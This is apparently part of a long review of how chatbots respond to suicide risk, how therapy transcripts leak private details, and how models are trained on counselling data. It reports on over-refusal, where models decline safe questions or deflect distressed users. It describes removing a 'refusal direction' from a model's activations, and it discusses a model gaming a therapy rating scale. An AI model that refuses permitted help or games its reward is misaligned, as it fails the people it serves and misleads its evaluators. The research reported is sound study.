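Warning signs may also appear in an earlier conversation. In May 2026, OpenAI introduced safety summaries, short notes about earlier signs of serious danger that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time. In difficult tests spanning several conversations, the summaries improved GPT-5.5 Instant's rate of safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others. OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates, so it is unclear how often the model still fails.

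### Tests with single messages

The best-known test appeared in the journal *Psychiatric Services* in August 2025. Ryan McBain of the RAND Corporation and colleagues wrote 30 questions about suicide, which experts sorted into five levels of risk according to how dangerous a direct answer could be. They put each question 100 times to ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, for 9,000 responses in all, according to the review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*

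All three chatbots declined to answer the very-high-risk questions about suicide, which McBain called "quite reassuring" in Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling* (2025). ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk ones. Psychiatric News' *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries* (2025) reports that the chatbots were less consistent on questions between these two levels. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered High Risk Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds* reports that ChatGPT directly answered questions in the second-highest risk category 78% of the time, yet the chatbots hesitated over some questions about getting help.

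Stamatis and colleagues repeated the test with newer models and with Ash. Their results are directly relevant to training on transcripts because Ash's makers pretrained it on de-identified psychotherapy data, then fine-tuned it on experts' annotations. The table shows how often each model answered directly.

| Risk level of the question | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | Ash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5% |
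| Medium | 62% | 69% | 66% | 18% |
| High | 34% | 79% | 56% | 0% |
| Very high | 0% | 14% | 0.2% | 0% |

Ash was far more cautious with dangerous questions, but it also rarely gave direct answers to questions that clinicians considered safe. A model that avoided the whole subject would score similarly. On another set of prompts about suicide and self-harm, Ash produced harmful content 0.4% of the time, compared with 12% to 44% for the three GPT models.

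It is hard to tell how much of this caution comes from the therapy data, because Ash's fine-tuning also taught it to detect and respond to suicide risk, and the researchers didn't test a version without the therapy data. Another version of the paper, *Beyond Simulations* (2026), adds three general-purpose models. Across all 30 questions, DeepSeek V3 answered directly 19% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 22% and Kimi K2 27%, compared with 11% for Ash. General-purpose models can evidently be nearly as cautious. Most of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

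A good response requires more than caution about answering dangerous questions. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* (Moore, Grabb et al., 2025) found that models including GPT-4o expressed stigma towards people with mental health conditions and encouraged delusional thinking. Larger and newer models of the time had the same problems. In one of the study's tests, described in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh et al., 2025), a user mentioned a recent loss and then asked a factual question with a possible link to suicide. GPT-4o answered the question and missed the danger.

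A model can also fail by refusing to talk. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models social media posts about suicide or self-harm from three datasets. Phi-4-mini, a small model, refused or deflected 21% to 28% of the posts, depending on the dataset, while most of the others rarely did so. But responses that engaged with a post could still be unsafe. On posts from a Reddit forum about suicidal thoughts, another model flagged at least one problem, such as inattention or inaccurate information, in 18% to 64% of responses, depending on which model wrote them.

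The researchers then gave the models labels for the signs of suicide risk that a classifier had found in each post. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on the Reddit posts fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, but the share of its responses with a problem rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. A written protocol, developed with clinicians, for acknowledging the person's distress, checking their immediate safety and helping them find support worked much better. With both the protocol and the labels, 1.9% to 3.3% of responses to the Reddit posts had a problem. A model rated the responses, so these figures don't show whether people in danger would find the responses helpful.

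Goel and colleagues also examined why models refuse. They compared a model's internal activity on ordinary harmful requests with its activity on harmless ones, leaving out anything about suicide. The difference gave them a direction, d, associated with refusing. They then removed that direction from the model's activity, h, as it read and answered the posts:

h ← h − ⟨h, d⟩d

Here d has length 1, and ⟨h, d⟩ measures how far the activity points along d. This reduced Llama's refusals from 34% to 0.3% on a set of Reddit posts chosen to include many it had refused. The model may therefore refuse a person in distress partly through the same mechanism it uses to refuse harmful requests. But the share of responses with a problem rose from 48% to 72%, so a developer cannot fix the model's responses just by suppressing refusals.

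### Tests with longer conversations

The 30 questions and the social media posts were single messages, so they could not test whether a model detects danger as it develops. OpenAI included longer conversations when it updated GPT-5 in October 2025. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal responses, analysing the model's replies and rating their safety. The responses they wrote are closer to Therabot's expert dialogues than to session transcripts.

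In difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable responses from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. An automated test rated 91% of the updated model's responses as meeting OpenAI's standards, up from 77% for the previous version of GPT-5. For psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms, the automated score rose from 27% to 92%. OpenAI also reports more than 95% reliability in long conversations that it chose because they were likely to cause failures, but it does not give their length.

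These are large improvements, but OpenAI set the standards and ran the tests. The tests also measure something different from the 30 questions. A reply could answer a high-risk question directly and still express concern and offer a crisis number. Stamatis and colleagues tested the GPT models without the other safeguards that a finished product such as ChatGPT may include.

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* uses 90 simulated conversations of up to 20 turns, in which the user's statements range from vague to explicit. A model judge agreed well with the consensus of clinicians (0.81 after correction for chance). But the clinicians had mixed views on how realistic the simulated users were and how well they followed their assigned style of disclosure. The test may therefore measure responses to indirect statements less accurately than the judge's agreement with clinicians suggests.

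In K-Bench, published in September 2026, Vowels and colleagues tested 33 models in 125 configurations on 200 simulated clients. Of these clients, 160 faced at least one of four risks: suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse. Conversations lasted up to 20 turns, and the risks could emerge gradually. Combined scores for handling risk ranged from 52 to 96 out of 100, with Claude Fable 5 scoring highest. The best general-purpose models therefore do well in long simulated emergencies.

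The models' clinical judgement was nearly perfect, with an average score of 99.8. Their scores for exploring the risk, which includes asking how immediate it is and what might protect the person, averaged 79.9 and ranged from 22.1 to 93.1. The weaker models could sound supportive to the man giving away his dog without finding out whether he was in danger. On average, instructions to act therapeutically and more reasoning before each reply both made almost no difference, though the instructions helped some weak models considerably.

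Some 20-turn conversations ended before the model reached safety planning or a referral, and K-Bench did not score those steps. The benchmark also tested models in English, and each test covered a single episode, so it provides little evidence about how models respond to someone who returns every night for a month.

Both long-conversation benchmarks depend on model judges, which can be too lenient. In *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation*, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 rated possible replies to suicidal statements. Their ratings correlated strongly with those of expert suicidologists, but GPT-4o scored 40 of the 48 replies higher than the experts did. A detailed scoring guide probably helps, since K-Bench's judge matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items.

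### Separate risk detectors

Many mental health products use a second program, called a risk detector, alongside the chatbot. It checks the user's messages for signs of danger and alerts a person or displays a crisis number. Lyra Health's *What AI With “Human-in-the-Loop” Means at Lyra* (2026) describes a detector for stated and implied risk that sends cases to a care team at any hour, but gives no accuracy figures.

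Talkspace has published more about its detector in *Just in time crisis response*, by Bantilan, Malgaroli and colleagues. The researchers gathered therapy transcripts from 1,864 clients and used therapists' suicide-prevention messages to find the relevant passages. Experts rated the risk in what the clients had written, from no risk to having a suicide plan. The researchers then trained a "bag-of-words" model on 85,216 labelled sentences. This kind of model uses the words in a sentence but not their order.

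The detector scored 82.78 on AUC, a measure where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Given one random sentence that contains risk and one that doesn't, it scores the risky sentence higher about 83% of the time. This is not the share of people in danger that it catches, which depends on the score at which it sends an alert. The published summary includes neither the share of risky sentences it catches nor its rate of false alarms.

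If a therapist missed a disclosure and wrote nothing about suicide, the researchers' search for examples would probably have missed it too. A detector that counts words would also find little evidence of risk in the message about the dog.

Cohen, Talkspace's chief executive, told TD Cowen (2026) that the company has used its suicide detector in human therapy since 2019. The detector alerts the therapist, who decides what to do. The company now also uses its risk detectors with its AI product, where clinicians monitor the alerts and can move a user to live therapy. Talkspace's *AI supports high-quality, human-first care* still cites the original accuracy figure, so it is unclear how well the detectors work on conversations with a chatbot.

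Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when danger is rare. As an illustration, suppose that 0.5% of messages come from someone at risk. The detector has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of those messages, and a specificity of 95%, meaning it correctly ignores 95% of the rest. For 100,000 messages, the results would be:

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
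| Detector sends an alert | 450 | 4,975 | 5,425 |
| Detector sends no alert | 50 | 94,525 | 94,575 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

Only 450 of the 5,425 alerts, about 8%, are correct, and the detector misses 50 messages. If the rate were 0.05%, as OpenAI estimates for ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of alerts would be correct. If it were 17%, the share of Sahar's chats that volunteers marked, about 79% would be correct. The same detector could therefore be useful on a crisis line but overwhelm the staff of a general-purpose assistant with false alerts.

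A second check can remove many false alarms. Suppose it keeps 90% of the true alerts and 5% of the false ones, and its mistakes are independent of the first detector's. It would leave 405 true alerts and about 249 false ones, so 62% of the remaining alerts would be true. But missed messages would rise from 50 to 95.

The threshold for an alert determines the balance between these errors. In Medical Xpress (2024), Swaminathan, who worked on a crisis detector called CMD-1, argues that the clinical teams who use a detector should set its threshold, rather than its developers. CMD-1's sensitivity and specificity were both 97%, and the time people waited for a response fell from over ten hours to ten minutes. If 0.5% of messages indicated risk, only about 14% of alerts from a detector this accurate would be correct.

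Ash combines a detector of this kind with a chatbot that is also trained to handle risk. The first stage of the detector flags messages broadly, and a slower language model checks them. In the audit of 20,000 sessions, a separate model flagged 800 for possible suicide risk or self-injury. The detector had caught 456 of these. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and confirmed suicide risk or self-injury in 80. In 77 of those 80, the chatbot had given crisis resources without the detector's help.

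The three remaining cases involved self-injury, not suicide. Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38%, or three of the 800 flagged sessions, but those three are nearly 4% of the 80 cases the detector missed. Clinicians didn't review sessions the model judge had passed over, so the true number of failures could be higher. Still, the audit is good evidence for having two safeguards, since the chatbot caught most of what the detector missed.

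### When a referral ends the conversation

Someone could die if a chatbot misses a disclosure, and several lawsuits allege that chatbots contributed to suicides. If a developer responded by lowering the threshold for alerts and answering every alert with a fixed message and a crisis number, some people in danger might stop talking when they received it. With an accuracy like that in the illustration, most people who received the message would not be in danger.

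Tang and colleagues surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. Users said refusals and standard referrals felt shaming or like losing a friend. One professional warned that someone already feeling hopeless might conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me". On a seven-point scale from harmful to helpful, professionals rated refusals 4.07 and users rated them 3.64.

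Most of the professionals nevertheless supported referring people to human care, because they considered a chatbot's replies too unpredictable in a crisis. One user, who lived ten minutes from a crisis centre, was angry about a referral from ChatGPT but later thought it had been right. Another avoided 988, the US crisis line, for fear that it would trace the call or that police would come for a welfare check.

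A helpline number is also of little use to someone who won't call it. Ajmani and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis. More than half had never tried a helpline, and only three were often or always likely to contact one. A third had chosen the chatbot partly because they feared that people would judge them. The survey covered only people who had used AI in a crisis, so it doesn't measure how people in general feel about helplines, but these are the people a chatbot's referral has to persuade. Many did contact a friend or take another constructive step after the conversation.

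Therabot was designed so that people didn't have to choose between the chatbot and human help. When its detector found a crisis, users got a button that connected them directly to emergency services or a crisis line, and a staff member called or texted them. The chatbot kept talking to them even if they refused other help. Jacobson told Hepburn that he would rather people kept using something they were already willing to engage with. A general-purpose assistant with hundreds of millions of users doesn't have enough staff to respond to every alert this way.

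However, the response to an alert can depend on how certain the danger is. Asking the man about the dog does little harm if he turns out to be emigrating, so even a weak sign justifies it. Sending the police to his home could frighten him and deter him from ever disclosing anything again, so it requires much stronger evidence. The clinicians' protocol in Goel and colleagues' study similarly gave different instructions for three levels of concern, and it reduced both refusals and unsafe responses.

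### Whether crisis-line transcripts could fill the gap

Crisis lines have thousands of conversations between people in danger and helpers trained to respond, which most counselling datasets lack. Their chats are also in text, like a chatbot's. Forums contain many disclosures too, but few skilled replies, and the version of Therabot trained on forum posts produced first-person statements of suicidal thoughts.

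The main obstacle to using crisis line chats as training data is privacy, since someone in acute distress is poorly placed to consider what might happen to the transcript (see "Privacy and consent of the people in the transcripts"). A crisis line could avoid publishing its chats by training a model on its own computers, which Astrin and colleagues' work on a single graphics card suggests is affordable. But this would not settle whether the clients had agreed to their chats being used.

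The transcripts would also share some limits of other counselling data. They rarely show whether the person was safe the next day. They also come from people who had already decided to ask for help, and who may disclose risk more directly than users of a general-purpose assistant, who might only hint at it. The helpers also assume in their replies that a supervisor is available and that their organisation can call an ambulance.

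Crisis-line data therefore seem better suited to training and testing detectors than to teaching a chatbot how to reply. A detector needs many examples of how people express danger, and it doesn't have to imitate the helper. But it would still need testing on ordinary conversations before a general-purpose assistant used it, because most of its false alarms would come from them. Labelled examples from other sources, such as TherapyGym's safety labels (see "Other ways to learn from counselling sessions"), could also help.

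Developers can shape the replies without exposing any clients if clinicians write example responses, as they did for OpenAI, or a protocol, as they did for Goel and colleagues. Clinicians can also write for a helper that, unlike a crisis-line volunteer, cannot make a phone call.

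## Privacy and consent of the people in the transcripts

Developers usually promise to protect the people in therapy transcripts by removing their names. In an invented session, a client tells her therapist, "I was the only midwife on the island the winter the ferry sank. Nobody knows I'd been drinking that night." Even if a program deleted her name, the island's name and the date, anyone who lived there would still recognise her from her job and the sinking.

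### How a story identifies someone

Life events are hard to hide because they are often what the session is about. *Towards Privacy-aware Mental Health AI Models* (2025) notes that discussing them can reveal private information through context alone. A stranger used to need hours of searching to follow such clues, but a language model with web search can now do it automatically.

*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested whether models could identify people from interviews that gave no names. It used 822 synthetic interviews based on what real people had published about themselves, and the researchers knew who each one was about. The five best model configurations identified the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. Three open models identified 15% to 28% without searching the web, using only what they had learned in training. Answers that the six strongest configurations with web search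 rated as high-confidence were right 89% to 97% of the time, so an attacker could use those and ignore the rest.

The researchers then masked names, places and organisations in a sample of interviews that models had been able to identify. At least one model still identified 85.3% of these interviews. Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, halving average accuracy. But in a counselling transcript, changing details about a client's job or family could leave the helper's replies making little sense.

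These rates are probably too high for most clients, because all 822 people had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit. Real interviews gave a lower figure. Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about AI in their work. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) notes that Anthropic had assured many of them in its interview script that their answers "won't be personally attributed to you". That study matched 6 of 24 interviews about specific research projects to the scientists who gave them. Across all 1,250, Wen and Li verified 43 matches, or 3.4%, but may have missed others because they had no list of true identities.

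A web search will find little about a client who has published nothing. But the person most interested in the midwife's session may be a former husband or an employer, who already knows the story and doesn't need a search to recognize it.

### What a trained model can reveal

Transcripts can leak even if nobody publishes them, because a model can memorise parts of its training data. *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* (2025) describes two common tests for such leaks. In an extraction test, researchers try to make the model reproduce its training text, often by giving it the beginning of a passage. In a membership inference test, they try to work out whether a particular text was in the training data. Membership alone can reveal private information, because anyone who learns that a clinic trained its model on someone's session also learns that the person had therapy.

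There seems to be no published rate of privacy leakage from models trained on real counselling sessions. The closest result is from *Towards Privacy-Preserving Mental Health Support with Large Language Models* (Xue, Tu and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned a model of eight billion parameters on synthetic counselling dialogues. In its strongest test of whether an attacker could tell which dialogues were in the training data, the attack had an AUC of 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

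The researchers also tried differential privacy, which limits how much any one source of data can affect the model. In their version, several institutions each train on their own sessions and share only the resulting change to the LoRA weights, Δ. Each institution first alters that change:

Δ′ = Δ · min(1, C/‖Δ‖) + noise

The first term shrinks the change if the change's length, ‖Δ‖, exceeds a limit, C. The random noise then hides much of what remains. A setting called ε controls the noise, and a lower ε adds more. With ε at 1, the attack's score fell only from 0.74 to 0.72. It was also 0.72 with ε at 7, which adds one-seventh as much noise. Since the amount of noise made so little difference, the attack may partly have been detecting something other than memorisation, such as a difference in topic between the two sets of dialogues.

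Tests on real medical records are more worrying. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models on 10,000 hospital records. Given the first 50 tokens of a record, the models reproduced a run of 30 tokens from it 2% to 5% of the time. With 500 tokens, they did so 28% to 31% of the time, but the same models without fine-tuning reached 7% to 9%, presumably by guessing stock phrases.

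One of the fine-tuned models reproduced 3,192 names, dates, ages and locations in 10,000 outputs. The researchers read 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with the records and found 30 identifying details that their automatic detector had missed, along with 98 other sensitive details, such as substance use and family relationships. Using a similar detector to clean the records before training would therefore leave many sensitive details in them. Stopping training early would not fully solve the problem either, because memorisation rose substantially by the third or fourth pass through the data, while diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh.

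How much a model reveals also depends on what the attacker already knows. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 378,035 family-medicine notes with the names left in. They then gave it different facts about a patient and had it write a note. The table shows how well these notes distinguished patients who had a diagnosis from those who did not, again measured by AUC.

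| What the attacker knows | Depression | PTSD | Bipolar disorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, marital status, job, number of children | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| The same, plus name and some medications | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Name, date of birth, last visit, provider and clinic | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.78 |

The facts in the last row could all appear in an appointment reminder, so someone in the patient's household might have them. With these facts, 95.9% of the generated notes contained text copied from the patient's records. About 36% of the copied text was standard wording that reveals nothing. But across the six diagnoses in the study, the average AUC was 0.22 higher for patients in the training data than for similar patients outside it, so the model was not relying on demographics alone.

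Removing names before training would block this particular attack, so the figures are closer to a worst case than to an estimate for counselling data. Developers can also remove other personal details, as the therapy company SonderMind does (see "Other ways to learn from counselling sessions"). But clients often return to the same events week after week, and models memorise repeated text more readily, so people who attend many sessions may be the most at risk of having their details exposed.

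### What the law allows

In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) of 1996 restricts how healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors use information that identifies a patient, but it doesn't restrict de-identified information. A company can de-identify a transcript by having an expert determine that the risk of identification is very small, or by removing 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most dates and most places smaller than a state. The second method is valid only if the company doesn't know that the remaining information could identify someone. The last of the 18 kinds is any other unique identifying characteristic, which could include being the only midwife on an island. Software that looks for names and dates would probably miss that detail.

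As the Proof News reporter Annie Gilbertson explains to Hepburn in *What's Happening With All Your Therapy App Messages?*, a company can then sell, share or publish the data. HIPAA does not require the company to ask the client before training a model on it.

HIPAA protects psychotherapy notes more strictly than other health records, and a provider usually needs the client's specific permission to disclose them. But the term covers only a therapist's own notes about a session, kept apart from the medical record. It excludes diagnoses, treatment plans and summaries of progress. Talkspace stores its transcripts in the medical record, so they probably don't qualify, even though they contain far more than most therapists write down.

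Many consumer apps and most general-purpose chatbots and life coaches fall outside HIPAA, because the people using them are not dealing with a healthcare provider or insurer. State privacy laws and rules against deceiving consumers may still apply. The same disclosure can therefore have different legal protection depending on whether a person makes it to a therapist or a chatbot.

Talkspace has a separate policy for its chatbot, Tee. The *Tee Privacy Policy* (2026) describes Tee as a well-being guide that does not provide treatment. It lets Talkspace use de-identified conversations for research, but describes such data as lacking "direct identifiers such as name and contact details". The midwife's sentence would fit that description without any changes. Talkspace promises not to give users' transcripts to employers, and bars the outside AI companies it uses from training on conversations.

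The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is stricter. It gives health information special protection, so a company generally needs explicit consent or another specific legal ground to use it. The Mozilla Foundation explains that consent must be freely given and expressed through an affirmative action. The law still covers a transcript with the names deleted if someone could reasonably identify the client. As re-identification becomes easier, fewer transcripts are likely to count as anonymous.

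### Crisis Text Line and Loris

An early dispute over this kind of data involved Crisis Text Line, a charity whose trained volunteers answer texts from people in distress in the United States. In January 2022, Politico reported that the charity had shared anonymised conversation data with Loris, a company it had created to sell customer-service software. According to a privacy guide by Omlumi, the purpose of the sharing was to train conversation models.

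Crisis Text Line replied that it had removed identifying details and that texters had agreed to its terms. Within days, it ended the arrangement and asked Loris to delete the data. The critics' objection applied even to anonymised data, because someone who texts about suicide may be glad for their words to train the next volunteer but object to a company using them to improve how a shop handles complaints.

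### Recording by healthcare companies

Recording is also becoming common in ordinary therapy, because software can listen to a session and draft the therapist's notes. The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) describes Abridge, a tool that the US healthcare company Kaiser Permanente began introducing in 2024. Clinicians must get a patient's consent before using it. Several clinicians said the consent process does not cover how long recordings are kept or who can access them, and that managers had refused to tell them. One therapist, who is also a union representative, said managers recommend Abridge to clinicians who face discipline for late notes, which she considers coercive.

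An executive at Kaiser's medical group said in a press release that the company had carefully reviewed and tested the tool, and that patients and doctors had received it well. That does not answer the clinicians' questions. However, recording a session for notes is different from training on it, and the clinicians' complaints are not evidence that Kaiser or Abridge trains AI on sessions.

Companies differ widely on whether they train AI on therapy sessions. The chief executive of Berries, another note-taking company, told NPR that the company deletes audio immediately and does not train on therapy content, according to Michigan Public. Glassman's *Opting out of de-identified data use for AI improvements* explains that Upheal uses sessions to improve its AI only if the client has opted in. But Jacobin's *Your Therapist's Notes Could Become Fodder For AI* (2025) found that some note-taking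 companies' terms allow them to sell therapy records and use them to train other AI products. A therapist who accepts such terms may be giving away information that belongs to the client.

WHYY's *The future of AI-powered therapy is here and mostly unregulated* describes a website that bought audio of therapy sessions from clients, some of whom had not told their therapists. One therapist suspected that the website was training a chatbot. A client's consent would not cover the therapist, or the relatives who come up in almost every session.

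### What Talkspace tells its clients

Talkspace has said that it trained its models on data from users who agreed to share it. Users appear to give that agreement by accepting the company's terms. Under Talkspace's *Informed Consent* (2026), a client who clicks "Create account" agrees that the company will record their communications and keep them as a transcript. The stated purpose is to support the therapist's evaluation and treatment plan. The document does not mention AI training but refers clients to a separate privacy notice.

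Talkspace's *Notice of Privacy Practices for Members* (2025) allows the company to use de-identified information "for any purpose, without your further authorization or consent", including to develop AI tools. Talkspace also promises never to sell medical information, but defines this as information that identifies the client, so the promise does not clearly cover de-identified sessions.

In August 2025, Talkspace's chief executive told investors more plainly that the company was building language models from its de-identified clinical data, which covered 12 years of therapy, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Talkspace boosts AI investments, plans to build out behavioral health LLMs*. Many of those clients had written to their therapists long before the current notice took effect. In 2022, the company's chief legal officer had told US senators that treatment data was "strictly used for therapeutic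 purposes", Proof News reports. The senators were asking about sharing data with technology companies. Talkspace might argue that building a mental health chatbot is a therapeutic purpose, but few clients would have understood the statement that way.

Proof News also found that European users can opt out of some uses of their data, while Americans can only request deletion. Its investigation began with a nurse practitioner who sued her former employer for pregnancy discrimination. The employer's lawyers got a court order for her Talkspace records, and everything she had typed to her therapist about her marriage and finances became evidence. Talkspace's attorney told Gilbertson that the company has never released transcripts and that only the client could have accessed these messages. Either way, the messages were available because the app had kept them, while most therapists would have had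 only a few lines of notes.

### Whether someone in distress can consent

A person looking for a therapist may be frightened, exhausted or short of money, and an app from their employer may be the only help they can get soon. If the app requires them to accept its data terms, refusing could mean going without care. Jodi Halpern, a psychiatrist and bioethicist, told Proof News that therapists have extensive training in informed consent, whereas app users "just click it".

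People in distress can still consent to sharing their transcripts, just as people in pain consent to surgery, and some would be glad for their experience to help someone else. Excluding them all would also remove the conversations a model most needs to learn from. The stronger objection is to asking at the wrong moment and making care depend on the answer. A company could ask weeks later, separately from treatment, explaining the risks and imposing no penalty for refusing. Even then, a client might agree to please their therapist, so someone other than the therapist should ask.

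Fewer people would probably agree, so a developer would have to accept a smaller and less representative dataset as the cost of real consent.

### Whether consent can be withdrawn

A client who changes their mind can ask a company to delete a transcript, but deleting it does not remove what a model has learned from it. Talkspace's notice lets clients revoke a written authorisation, except where the company has already acted on it.

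Training the model on something else does not reliably make it forget. In one experiment, Li and colleagues found that a model retained up to 87% of the passages memorised in pretraining after it was fine-tuned on new medical tasks. The surest way to remove a client's sessions is to train again without them, which is very expensive if they were part of pretraining. It is much cheaper if they were used only in LoRA fine-tuning, because the developer can discard the added matrices and train new ones on the remaining sessions.

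De-identification can also make it harder for clients to withdraw, because a company that has done it properly may no longer know which transcripts are theirs. Keeping a list that links clients to their transcripts would make withdrawal possible, but an attacker could steal the list. Most clients can reliably refuse only before training begins.

### Whether recording changes what people say

A client who knows that a company may keep and reuse a session might leave out an affair, a crime or a thought of suicide. The transcripts would contain fewer of the disclosures that a model most needs to handle well, and the client's therapy would suffer too.

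The size of this effect is uncertain. The nurse practitioner wrote candidly in an app that visibly stored her messages, and millions of people confide in chatbots that do the same. People may hold back only when something reminds them who else could read their words, such as a news story about a court case. Researchers could test this by giving clients different explanations of how a company will use their sessions, then privately asking them what they left out.

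Recording could also change which helpers appear in the data. The Kaiser therapist who objected to Abridge chose not to use it, so it did not record her sessions. If the therapists most protective of their clients' privacy tend to refuse, a model trained on the recordings would learn less from those therapists.

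## Other ways to learn from counselling sessions

A developer can use counselling sessions without training a model to repeat what the helpers said. The table lists five ways to do this, each of which avoids some but not all of the problems of imitation.

| Approach | What the model learns from | Failure it reduces | Failure it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Descriptions of helpers' techniques | Exposure of clients' lives | Using a technique at the wrong moment |
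| Reward from a rating scale | Scores for its own simulated sessions | Filler and aimless sessions | High scores without real help |
| Preferences | Choices between candidate replies | Copying helpers' weak replies | Replies that read well but miss danger |
| Selection by outcome | Sessions with clients who improved | Copying help that didn't work | Credit for improvement that would have happened anyway |
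| Testing only | Nothing | Memorised sessions | Faults the model already has |

### Reducing sessions to technique

SonderMind, a therapy company, has offered a trial version of its chatbot, Sonder, since December 2025. Sonder began as a general-purpose model with detailed instructions and added safeguards. Reed and Clarke (2026) explain in *Toward Clinically Grounded LLMs* why their company later fine-tuned a model. They argue that instructions limit what a model does in extreme cases but don't change what it does by default. For example, a model with instructions may still warmly agree with a user who writes "my ex is such a narcissist".

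The company has data from millions of sessions but does not train on the transcripts themselves. Its software removes identifying details, cleans the text, and obscures or replaces anything that could still point to a person. It then reduces each session to its "therapeutic dynamics" (the structure of the exchange, the type of therapy and the therapist's technique) and discards the facts of the client's life. The company trains LoRA matrices on what remains, then checks whether the model has memorised anything specific.

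The session with the man who kept his bank letters in a drawer might become "Client changes the subject after a suggestion. Helper points this out and asks how the suggestion felt." This summary omits the debt and the brother, just as a summary of the midwife's session would omit the island, so distillation protects privacy much better than deleting names. But it also omits the clues that would distinguish him from the client who had borrowed money from his brother, and if the software misreads a session, the summary will teach the wrong lesson. Reed and Clarke acknowledge that a summary must leave out enough detail to limit the risk of leaks while keeping enough to learn from.

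They don't explain how a summary becomes a training example. A chatbot has to write sentences, so some program presumably turns the summaries back into dialogue. The result would resemble a synthetic dialogue with a realistic plan, and the simulated clients might again be too easy to help.

Reed and Clarke report that the fine-tuned model behaves more like human clinicians in guided discovery, pacing and interpersonal effectiveness, uses a wider range of techniques, and disagrees with users more readily. They give no figures, and the evidence comes from a model judge that scored conversations with simulated users. More disagreement is an improvement only if the model disagrees when the user is wrong, which they don't address. They also don't mention asking clients for permission to use their sessions.

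### Rewarding good scores in simulated sessions

In reinforcement learning, a model tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to do what scored well. Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026), in *TherapyGym*, used this method to teach CBT to Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Their procedure has four steps:

1. A second model plays a client, using one of about 13,000 profiles that the researchers expanded from the 106 in Patient-Ψ.
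2. The two models talk for ten turns, five each. They do this four times for each profile.
3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reads each session and scores the helper from 0 to 6 on the skills in the CTRS. It also flags four safety failures: giving medical advice, and failing to address a crisis, abuse or severe difficulty in daily life.
4. A program turns the scores into a reward and adjusts Qwen to make the better sessions more likely.

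The reward for a session is:

R = Σ s_i/6 − 0.1v

Here s_i is the score on skill i, and v is the number of safety failures. The sum covers nine of the 11 skills, because clinicians agreed too little about the other two, guided discovery and the application of CBT techniques. The program then compares each session with the others for the same client:

A = (R − average) / standard deviation

If four sessions score 2, 4, 4 and 6, the average is 4 and the standard deviation is about 1.4, so A is −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Training then makes everything the helper wrote in the fourth session more likely and everything it wrote in the first less likely. This reinforces even a clumsy reply if the rest of the session was good, though such errors should partly cancel out over the 17,920 sessions in the main run. The researchers estimate that this run cost about $700.

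Two clinicians on the team rated 20 of the model's sessions from before training and 20 from after, without knowing which were which. On a scale from 0 to 1, average skill rose from 0.15 to 0.57, and the average rate of safety failures fell from 0.38 to 0.20. The trained model still failed to address a crisis in about a fifth of sessions, down from half, and it handled abuse no better than before. A clinician from outside the team rated 20 of the sessions and found a similar gain in skill, from 0.19 to 0.69.

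The researchers also tried other methods on the same model. In one, they used ordinary fine-tuning on therapists' replies from CBT sessions in the Alexander Street collection. In another, they used preference training on pairs of the model's own sessions that Claude had scored. In a third, they left the model unchanged and had a program use Claude's feedback to improve the model's instructions. The table shows Claude's scores, again from 0 to 1.

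| Method | All 11 skills | Understanding | Interpersonal effectiveness | Guided discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Imitating therapists | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Preference training | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| Better instructions | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.26 |
| Reward training | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

Imitating human therapists made the model worse overall, which fits what happened when the Dartmouth team trained Therabot on transcripts. The format may explain part of the drop, because a reply such as "mm-hmm" uses up one of only five turns. The comparison also favoured reward training, since Claude both supplied the reward and scored the results. But two other model judges also rated the reward-trained model well above the original, and the gain held with two simulated clients not used in training. Scores for guided discovery rose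 sharply even though it was not part of the reward, so the model learned more than the nine skills it was rewarded for.

This kind of training can be hard to get working. *The Thinking Therapist* reports repeated failures when a model judge supplied the reward, partly because the model being trained was small and the judge's scores were too uneven a signal. The researchers used a preference method instead.

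### How a model can satisfy the scale without helping

A rating scale lists signs of good therapy, and a model can learn to produce those signs without providing good therapy. Huang and colleagues tested the crudest way of doing this by inserting CBT phrases into 320 sessions. The average number of phrases per session rose from 1.9 to 6.4, but Claude's scores did not go up.

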